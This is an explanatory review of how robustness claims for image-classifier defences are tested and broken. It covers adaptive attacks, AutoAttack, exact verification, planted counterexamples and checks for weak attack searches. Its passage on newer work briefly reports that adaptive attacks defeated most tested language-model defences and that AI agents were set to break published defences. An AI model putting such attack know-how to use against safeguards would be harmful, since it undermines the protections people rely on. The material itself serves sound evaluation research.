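K-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes gradients useless. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly and the gradient at any point describes only a tiny region. The designers assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than attacks that only query the network. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts around each point, and 100 steps of this attack were enough to break the defense.

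The error-correcting defence combines several networks, each of which splits the classes into two groups differently. The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%, and the designers' attack had clearly failed. The code applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that produced unstable gradients. The remedy was mostly to remove that chain before computing the gradient.

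Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's predictions. The designers' adaptive attack averaged several adversarial examples, each produced separately by an attack that had not worked. An attack that instead averaged the gradients at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the blending. Most of the remaining robustness came from the network's adversarial training.

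An attack with a bad objective can fail even if its optimiser is perfect. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong detectors, but the correct detector's score could rise just as much, leaving the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class at a time relative to the others. The defence had impressed them, and they had initially expected it to survive.

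Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques to attack all thirteen defences. The designers had not matched their own attacks well to their defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this matching.

### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Croce and Hein wanted a test that works reasonably well on any defence without tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

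- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack uses random search with up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients.

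The second attack is designed to avoid the vanishing gradients that extreme confidence causes. In its untargeted form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{m}{h_{(1)}-h_{(3)}}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $h_{(1)}$ and $h_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cannot flatten the loss.

Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 networks without random components. They measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one network, and the result for that one was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Most networks trained in the style of Mądry and colleagues lost a few points.

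Running several different attacks was essential. One CIFAR-10 network had 89% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20%. Someone who had run only APGD-CE on the first network, or only FAB on the second, would have reported that the network was highly robust.

AutoAttack still isn't designed for the particular defence it tests. It cut the k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy to 18.5%, but Tramèr and colleagues built an attack for this defence and cut the accuracy of a network of the same kind to 0.16%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists each network's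 accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure from any source.

### The pattern since 2020

A standard set of attacks can still give misleading results on a new kind of defence. "Ensemble everything everywhere", from 2024, classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers, and combines them with an unusual voting rule. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy further, to 54%. They then replaced the voting rule with a simple average, attacked that version, and used the resulting images against the real defence, which lowered accuracy to 33%. The attack transferred because the two versions were nearly the same network. Averaging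 over the defence's randomness and making several smaller improvements to the attack lowered accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

These percentages come from 100 test images per dataset, so they are uncertain by a few points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say that new defences of this type need "a high degree of evidence", because attacks had eventually broken all earlier ones except those based on adversarial training.

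The attackers' first attempt also contained an error. It ran several attack stages in a row and measured the allowed shift from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the final change could be ten times the limit. One of the defence's designers found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but a reported break needs checking too. The simplest check is to save the altered images and have a separate program measure the shift and classify them.

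Gradient problems still turn up in newer methods. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes gradient masking under certain settings in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. It also reports that defences that purify images with diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) computed incorrect gradients through the purification step.

Defences for language models have a similar record. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), and adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

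Some of this work no longer needs a person. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 75 image defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of the 51 from real research code. The best agent on the research code broke 21%. Agents have become much more capable since these early-2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to what automated attackers can do now. They are still evidence against the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

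### Whether anyone can satisfy the standard

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) acknowledges that nobody can test a defence against every future attack, and recommends finding out why existing attacks fail. Defensive distillation, the method it examines, trains a network in a way that produces very large scores, which make the gradients vanish. An attacker can recover the gradients by dividing the scores by a constant, so an attack that fails only because they vanished shows nothing about robustness.

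Researchers can also roughly measure how strong an evaluation is, for example by giving the search more resources and seeing whether accuracy falls. Tramèr and colleagues did this with ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. The designers had used ten small steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which further steps made no difference. Three random starts reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

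At 250 steps the search had levelled off, yet one image in ten was still wrongly counted as robust. A plateau shows only that one procedure has stopped improving, and others may still succeed. Researchers can learn more by comparing different kinds of attack, or by planting an adversarial example and checking that the search finds it, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes. Comparisons with gradient-free search are still used. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly every type of model, as expected, but it revealed masking in one.

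Tramèr and colleagues had to decide when to stop attacking asymmetrical adversarial training, because their attack left its accuracy well above 0%. They argued that this figure was unlikely to be far from the defence's true accuracy under attack. The defence and the attack were both simple, the defence had no obvious source of masking, and doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only another percentage point. They also noted that changes which strongly raised a detector's score produced recognisable pictures of its class, as happens with other robust networks. That last reason now looks weak, because "Ensemble everything everywhere" had the same property and its accuracy still fell to 11%.

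Adversarial training shows that a defence can do well by this standard. SPSA, AutoAttack and the attacks of Athalye and colleagues lowered its accuracy under attack by at most a few percentage points, but lowered that of many other defences by tens of points. If the standard were impossible to satisfy, all defences would fail it equally.

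## How far attacks fall short where the true worst case is known

On a small enough network, an exact solver can find the true worst case, and researchers can compare an attack's result with it. Most networks are too large for this, so nobody can measure how often an attack on them finds an adversarial example when one exists.

### The nearest adversarial example

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared attacks with the true worst case on a fully connected MNIST network with three layers, 24 hidden neurons in each and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of test images correctly. They also trained a second version against PGD. For each network, they took ten test images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 tasks per network.

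For every task, an iterative gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner first looked for the smallest change that produced the wanted digit. The team then used Reluplex, an exact solver, to check whether a smaller change would also work. They repeated this with a binary search until they knew the smallest possible change to within 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The solver often ran out of time. For the tasks it finished under the ℓ∞ rule, the averages were:

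| Training | Tasks finished | Change found by the attack | Smallest possible change | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Against PGD | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

Because of these averages, Carlini and colleagues call iterative attacks near-optimal and see support for the 2017 conjecture about first-order attacks. The equal gaps also suggest that training against PGD did more than make the network resistant to gradient search. On the 35 tasks that the solver finished for both networks, the smallest change that could fool the network rose from 0.039 for the ordinary network to 0.165 for the PGD-trained one, although in seven of the 35 the PGD-trained network was easier to fool.

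On individual tasks, the attack could fall much further short than it did on average. In many tasks, the smallest change that fooled the network was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found, and for the digit 9 on the PGD-trained network the gap was 21% to 47%. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. When the team first moved the image slightly towards the known best answer, gradient descent found that answer. Moving the image in random directions did not help much, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on random restarts.

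A gap in distance leads to a wrong verdict only at some values of ε. If the smallest change that fools the network is 0.15 and the smallest the attack finds is 0.21, the image wrongly appears safe only when ε is between those two numbers. An average gap of 12% could mean few missed images or many. The tasks also required a particular wrong digit, while a real attacker could use whichever of the nine is easiest. Having that choice helps less than one might expect, because an image with a large gap for one digit tended to have large gaps for the others too.

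### How many images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues counted the missed images directly by running PGD and their integer-programming solver on the same networks. In five cases the solver settled every MNIST test image, so the true error under attack is known exactly:

| Training | ε | Error without an attack | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Foolable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
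| Against PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column excludes images that the network gets wrong without any change, since finding those takes no search. PGD's shortfall looks smaller in percentage points of accuracy than as a share of the images that an attacker could have turned into mistakes. At ε = 0.1, PGD was off by less than one point on both networks but missed more than a tenth of those images.

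The same thing happened on two CIFAR-10 networks with certified training, where the solver left only a few images undecided. PGD understated the error by at least 1.6 percentage points for shifts of 2 brightness levels and at least 0.8 points for shifts of 8. It therefore missed at least 15% and 18%, respectively, of the images on which an allowed attack could fool the network.

### Why the misses gather near ε

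Tjeng and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example and ran PGD from one random start on each. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

A gradient search succeeds only if it starts somewhere from which its steps lead to an adversarial example. If such starting points fill a share $p$ of the allowed set, then $n$ independent random starts succeed with probability

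$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When the nearest adversarial example is only just inside the limit, the adversarial part of the allowed set may be a thin region at its edge, so $p$, the chance that a single start succeeds, may be very small. If $p$ is 1%, 300 starts find an adversarial example 95% of the time. If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 starts find one only 0.1% of the time. Tjeng and colleagues used a single start, so restarts would have recovered some of the misses, but the formula gives no reason to expect that they would have recovered all of them.

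They warn that somebody could exploit this weakness to produce a network that only looks robust, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below ε. The network would do well under PGD even though an allowed attack could fool it.

In practice, an image whose nearest adversarial example lies at 0.99ε is arguably almost safe, and ε is usually a round number anyway. Running the attack with a slightly larger budget would also help find such examples if the adversarial region widens beyond ε. But it does not have to widen, and an adversarial example can also lie in a tiny isolated area.

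### Networks built around a known mistake

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with pockets of this kind to test verifiers. When a verifier reports a proof for an input on which every attack has failed, there is usually no way to tell whether the proof is correct. This problem had already arisen in the 2023 verification contest, where the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a task on vision transformers, and the proofs later turned out to be unsound. In the *SoundnessBench* networks, the right answer is known in advance because the counterexamples were planted.

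Zhou and colleagues trained small networks on only 20 artificial inputs each. Each input consists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels chosen at random. For each of ten inputs, they picked a random point near a corner of that input's allowed set, where every number has shifted by 98% to 100% of ε (0.2 or 0.5, depending on the network). They trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting attacks everywhere else in the set.

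These two goals conflict, and it took two techniques to reconcile them:

- A capped penalty. Cross-entropy would keep increasing the wrong class's lead at the planted point, which makes the point easier for an attack to find. The team used a penalty that stops once the lead reaches 0.01.
- A memory of earlier attacks. Correcting the mistakes from the newest attack often undid earlier corrections, so the team trained on the altered inputs from the last 300 passes through the data together.

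Training took 5,000 passes, with up to 150 PGD restarts of 150 steps each. All 260 planted points ended up misclassified. The team then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted case in which an attack succeeded. That left 206 hidden counterexamples, or 79% of the planted cases. This percentage is more informative than the attacks' failure on all 206, because the team kept only the cases that the attacks missed.

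On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified point. It averaged 0.00026 for a network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 for one with ε = 0.2. The first network has 25 input numbers, and a cube reaching 0.00026 in every direction would fill about $10^{-82}$ of its allowed set. The real pockets of misclassified points may be longer in some directions, but a random start has practically no chance of landing in one. Because the wrong class leads by so little, a gradient search probably also has little slope to follow.

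### Which verifiers approved them

The team ran four verifiers on the 206 cases, allowing 100 seconds per case. They tested two of the verifiers with both ways of splitting a problem, by neuron and by input range, and tried two versions of Marabou.

| Verifier | Wrong approvals | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting neurons, 7 when splitting inputs | Two networks with average pooling |
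| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting neurons, 4 when splitting inputs | The same two networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One network with tanh units, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a software library that both use. The library assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer are spaced exactly one window width apart, and when they were not, it produced invalid bounds without warning. The test cases helped the library's developers fix the bug. Because both verifiers relied on this library, agreement between them would have been poor evidence that either was right. Marabou's developers suspect that its error came from how it interacts with an external optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

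The two zeros are less impressive than they look, because neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou can handle the vision transformers, and a verifier can't wrongly approve an input if it runs out of time first. PyRAT proved at most 45% of the inputs without planted counterexamples for any type of network, and none for some types.

Zhou and colleagues also checked how large a bug has to be before SoundnessBench catches it. They changed α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to compute ranges that were too narrow, and tested them on four networks. The first wrong approval came when the ranges had shrunk by between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and the verifier, so a smaller error would have gone unnoticed on those networks. A clean result on SoundnessBench is therefore only weak evidence that a verifier has no bugs, although a wrong approval proves that it has one.

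### What the planted cases imply for ordinary networks

SoundnessBench shows that AutoAttack and a very intensive PGD search can both fail to find an adversarial example when one exists, even if the input has only ten numbers. So a rule that declares an input safe when these attacks fail cannot be correct for every network.

It is much less clear how often this happens in networks that weren't designed to hide examples from attacks. Hiding the examples was difficult. When the team replaced the memory of earlier attacks with ordinary adversarial training, no planted example stayed hidden in any of four settings, with five training runs each. Without the capped penalty, an average of 0 to 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it. This suggests that ordinary training rarely produces such well-hidden examples by accident. It doesn't rule them out, because training without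 the memory had trouble converging, so the attacks may have found other mistakes nearby.

Ordinary adversarial training could also leave a network with mainly the mistakes that PGD misses, but the exact results show little sign of this. Carlini and colleagues measured the same average gap with and without training against PGD, and in Tjeng and colleagues' table, PGD missed 12% of the foolable images on the PGD-trained network. Results for ordinary networks are probably much closer to these figures than to those from SoundnessBench. But the exact results come mostly from small MNIST networks, so applying them to a network with hundreds of millions of parameters is a guess.

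### The bracket for CIFAR-10 in 2026

The exact worst-case accuracy of large CIFAR-10 networks is unknown, but it lies between their certified accuracy and their accuracy under attack. In April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench for pixel shifts of up to 8 brightness levels was 73.71%, from a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

The highest certified accuracy is much lower, and the result is older. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.78%, also using synthetic training images. Results published in 2026 for standard ReLU networks are still below that. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reaches 35.84%, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this setting from one comparison because Lipschitz-based methods have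 long been ahead there.

A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change. In the version used for ℓ∞ attacks, if no pixel value moves by more than ε, no score moves by more than ε. The correct score can fall by at most ε and a rival can rise by at most ε, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2ε. If ε is 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, every correctly classified image with a margin above 0.063 is therefore safe. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, their tutorial on such networks, that this gives a certificate from a single run of the network, with no separate verifier.

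The 41.78% and the 73.71% belong to different networks. Together they imply only that the most robust of the known networks has a true robust accuracy somewhere between the two. Bounds for one and the same network look quite different:

| Network | Unaltered images | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, a Lipschitz network | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |
| ReLU network with certified training, 2026 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
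| Same architecture, trained only against attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

The SortNet figures are from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which used PGD as the attack. The other two rows are from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which used AutoAttack and trained the network in the second-to-last row with the one in the last row as its teacher. The "about 0%" comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could prove safe within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a provable share of up to 26%.

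### Why the width does not show which bound is loose

The true robust accuracy of a network splits its bracket into two parts:

$$\text{attacked}-\text{certified}=(\text{attacked}-\text{true})+(\text{true}-\text{certified})$$

The first part is what the attack missed, and the second is what the verifier failed to prove. Experiments measure only the sum of the two, which is 42 points in the last row of the table. The figures would be the same if the network were robust on 41% of the images and the verifier were too weak to prove it, or if the network were robust on 5% and AutoAttack had missed the rest. Brau and colleagues note that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, so a network can be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it.

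Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact worst-case accuracy of five small MNIST networks, which shows how much of the gap between PGD's upper bound and the best earlier proven lower bound was due to the attack. For the certified network at ε = 0.2, the bounds were 82.50% and 90.46% and the true value was 89.32%, so the attack accounted for 14% of the gap. At ε = 0.4, the bounds were 37.51% and 60.78% and the true value was 51.02%, so the attack accounted for 42%. For the PGD-trained network, it accounted for 11%. The proof was looser than the attack every time, but by very different amounts, and five small networks are not enough to predict the split for a large one.

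Setting a network's smallest weights to zero can also greatly narrow the bounds on its true error under attack. For one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues could only place this error between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The error on unaltered images barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the solver finished far more often and placed the true error under attack between 15.03% and 18.26%. The solver's time limit had probably caused most of the original gap, though the two networks' true errors may differ.

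A stronger attack can also lower the upper end. On RobustBench, a network using the MeanSparse method had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but an attack fitted to the method lowered this to 73.10%. Another entry, built around a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. For the top-ranked network, the best known figure still comes from AutoAttack.

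Brackets can still show which of two networks is more robust. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the certified network in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* had a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its teacher had an attacked accuracy of 93.83%. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the certified network is more robust on that test set. On CIFAR-10, the network with the record certified accuracy of 41.78% is provably more robust than every network on RobustBench with a lower attacked accuracy. MadryLab's network has an attacked accuracy of 44.04% under the best attacks, so its true robust accuracy can be at most 2.3 points higher than that of the best certified network.

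## How to check that an attack search was strong enough

On large networks, nobody can compare an attack with the true worst case. But researchers can check whether a search missed an adversarial example that must exist, and they can test the search on a network with a planted adversarial example. The weakest checks need only the published accuracy figures. The strongest check amounts to a proof, because it combines a very large number of test points with a limit on how fast the margin can change.

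### Results that cannot be right

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines list results that should make a reader distrust an evaluation. Most of these results are suspicious because an attacker can ignore extra options, so having more of them can never leave the attacker worse off.

The clearest sign of a weak search is that it sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. The attacker could then replace the photograph with one from another class, so the success rate should be 100%. A milder check sets the limit large enough to turn every image grey, where accuracy should be no better than guessing. The error-correcting defence failed this check because its reported accuracy was far higher. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of another digit is below 9, so any claim of a larger median distance to the nearest adversarial example must be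 wrong.

Accuracy also must not rise as ε grows, because the larger allowed set contains the smaller one. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. If it does worse, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at every step. A loss that keeps moving the wrong way often means the steps are too large.

An attacker who knows the network's parameters (a white-box attacker) can always ignore them and run an attack that only queries the network (a black-box attack). A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is therefore strong evidence of gradient masking. This happened with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under the ℓ2 rule.

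This comparison has to be made image by image. Suppose a gradient attack fools 50 images in 100 and a black-box attack fools 40, including ten that the gradient attack did not. Together they fool 60, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 40%, not 50%, which the averages alone would not reveal. Even random noise can expose images that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images.

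The search also had too few steps if doubling the number lowers accuracy. For shifts of 8 brightness levels, white-box attacks generally stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and one white-box attack needed a million steps. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

One check for a defence that relies on randomness is to fix the random choice and attack again. If the attack still fails, the randomness was not the cause, and the attack probably has some other fault.

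If one attack finds an altered image that fools the network and a supposedly stronger attack missed it, that image proves the stronger attack's search was incomplete. The absence of such warning signs is much weaker evidence that a search was strong enough. For example, the attack on the ensemble diversity defence had levelled off before other attacks broke the defence completely. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, and they note that the 2017 evaluation by Mądry and colleagues fails at least one, although the defence it tested is among the strongest known.

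### Six automatic indicators

Many researchers did not apply these guidelines, partly because doing so takes skill and time. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore automated some of the checks. Their program monitors a gradient attack and looks for six kinds of failure:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Replace the faulty step with a smooth one when computing gradients |
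| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | An image along the way fooled the network, but the last one does not | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute network but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
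| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | Change the loss that the attack uses |

Two of these need a numerical threshold. To measure instability, the program draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image. With $L_0$ for the loss at the image and $L_i$ for the loss at the random points, it computes

$$V=\min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\;1\Big)$$

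and reports a failure if $V$ is at least 10%. To check whether the search had finished, it records the best loss reached so far at every step. If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, the search stopped too early.

Pintor and colleagues found a common programming error, called silent success, in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network. AutoAttack had a related fault in that it returned the original image when it found no adversarial example, which made its output misleading for transfer attacks.

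Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then applied the remedies:

| Defence | Original accuracy | Indicators that triggered | Accuracy after the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
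| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial examples | 77% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3% |

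PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on an undefended network and to 48% on an adversarially trained one, and no indicator triggered in either case. On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still triggered after the remedies. The attack was probably still too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of a network of the same kind to almost zero.

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences knowing that the original evaluations were wrong, which made the test easier than it looks. They then tried six networks from leading venues whose evaluations had no known failures. Even with no limit on how much it could change an image, improved PGD failed on two to five of ten images for five of the networks, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

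If an unlimited search fails, that proves the attack can get stuck, but not that it got stuck inside the allowed set. The unlimited search may move far from the photograph and get stuck somewhere that a search within 8 brightness levels would never reach.

Pintor and colleagues are more cautious when no indicator triggers, because a different attack may still succeed. They compare the indicators with software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

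### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators depend on what an attack does while it runs. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a more direct check called the binarization test. It changes the defended network so that an adversarial example must exist, then runs the original attack to see whether it finds one.

Nearly every classifier consists of many layers that turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a last linear layer that turns these into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers, because they are usually what makes a defence hard to attack, and replaces only the last layer. For one test image, it works as follows:

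1. Draw random inner points, which lie well inside the allowed set, and add the original image to them.
2. Draw one or more random boundary points, which lie exactly at distance ε.
3. Compute the features of all these points with the defended network.
4. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner points and one for the boundary points. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
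5. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have about the same range as the original ones, since very large or small scores can make weak attacks fail.
6. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.
7. Try about as many random points in the allowed set as the attack used queries.

The new classifier puts the original image in the first class and every boundary point in the second, so each boundary point is an adversarial example within the agreed limit. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs a score of at least 0.95 to pass. The success rate of the random search shows how difficult the test was.

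If a defence includes a detector, an attack has to pass two tests. In the first, the team uses only boundary points that the detector accepts, so the attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. But an attack that ignores the detector can pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything in the new task. In the second test, the attack therefore has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

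The team applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were all too weak, and 11 of those evaluations failed it. The most extreme case was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack scored 0.04, meaning it found an adversarial example for only 4% of images even though every image had one. The evaluation code had let the network's batch normalisation statistics keep changing during the attack. After the team froze these and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0. The corrected attack also lowered the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

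A test score also roughly estimates the probability $s$ that an attack finds an adversarial example when one exists. Suppose we are 90% sure that an image has an adversarial example. If $s$ is 0.04, a failed attack lowers this to 89.6%, so the original evaluation provided almost no evidence of robustness.

A detector by Yang and colleagues was the other defence that nobody had broken before. The original attack on it scored 0.26 on the first test and 0.63 on the second, because it targeted only the classifier. An attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

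### Why two faulty evaluations passed

Sen and colleagues had a working attack but mistakenly used it to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label. If the network was already wrong about an image, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The binarization test checks the attack but not the code that calls it. It cannot reveal this error because the new classifier always labels the original image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same.

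The feature-scattering defence of Zhang and Wang passed because its test was too easy. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and the team could not find settings that lowered this rate. An attack can do well on such a test without being much better than guessing. The team suspects that many more inner points would have made the test hard enough.

The test's difficulty depends largely on where the new last layer puts the border between its two classes. The closer the border is to the boundary points, the fewer adversarial examples there are to find. The team varied the border's position for a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, using three attacks of different strength. On the real defence, PGD left 32.32% accuracy, an improved PGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As the test became harder, the scores of both PGD attacks and random search fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0. The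 test therefore separated FAB from the two weaker attacks only at the harder settings.

A test can also be too hard, if the planted examples are harder to find than those in the real defence. The team recommends starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that rate fails the test, and one that does should also score well above random search. Researchers have considerable freedom in choosing the settings, so a published score means little without the random search rate next to it.

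Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a failed attack. Even a well-tuned test changes the last layer, and the original classifier may have adversarial examples that are much harder to find. The *SoundnessBench* networks show how hard to find such examples can be in a trained network.

An adversarial example proves that a network can be fooled on that image, even if the search that found it fails the test. For four of the 13 defences, the improved attacks scored below 0.95 but still greatly reduced accuracy.

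### The best known attack as a yardstick

Researchers can also run many attacks and keep the best result for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this with 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It used attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network, and converted the results of other attacks to the same measure. Each attack was limited to the same total number of forward and backward passes through the network. The program kept the best image each attack found, which avoids the silent-success error.

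For a correctly classified image $i$, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest successful change that one attack found and $d_i^*$ the smallest that any of the attacks found. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest of the $d_i^*$. The attack's optimality on that network is

$$\frac{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0-\min(d_i,\varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0-d_i^*\big)}$$

This is equivalent to Cinà and colleagues' definition, which uses areas under the curve of accuracy against ε. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better on any image. They rank the attacks by their average score over several networks.

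For example, three images might have best known changes of sizes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. An attack finds changes of 0.1 and 0.3 for the first two and nothing for the third. The numerator is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4, the denominator is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5, and the optimality is 80%. The failure on the third image does not lower the optimality, because that image sets $\varepsilon_0$ to 0.4. The index therefore gives little weight to the images that are hardest to attack, which are often the ones in dispute.

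Results vary widely between implementations of the same attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that APGD, the improved PGD in AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such differences to factors like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. The 2024 benchmark also uncovered five programming errors in attack code. Readers can therefore tell little about an attack's strength from its name unless the paper also identifies the code and settings.

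### The attack frontier in 2026

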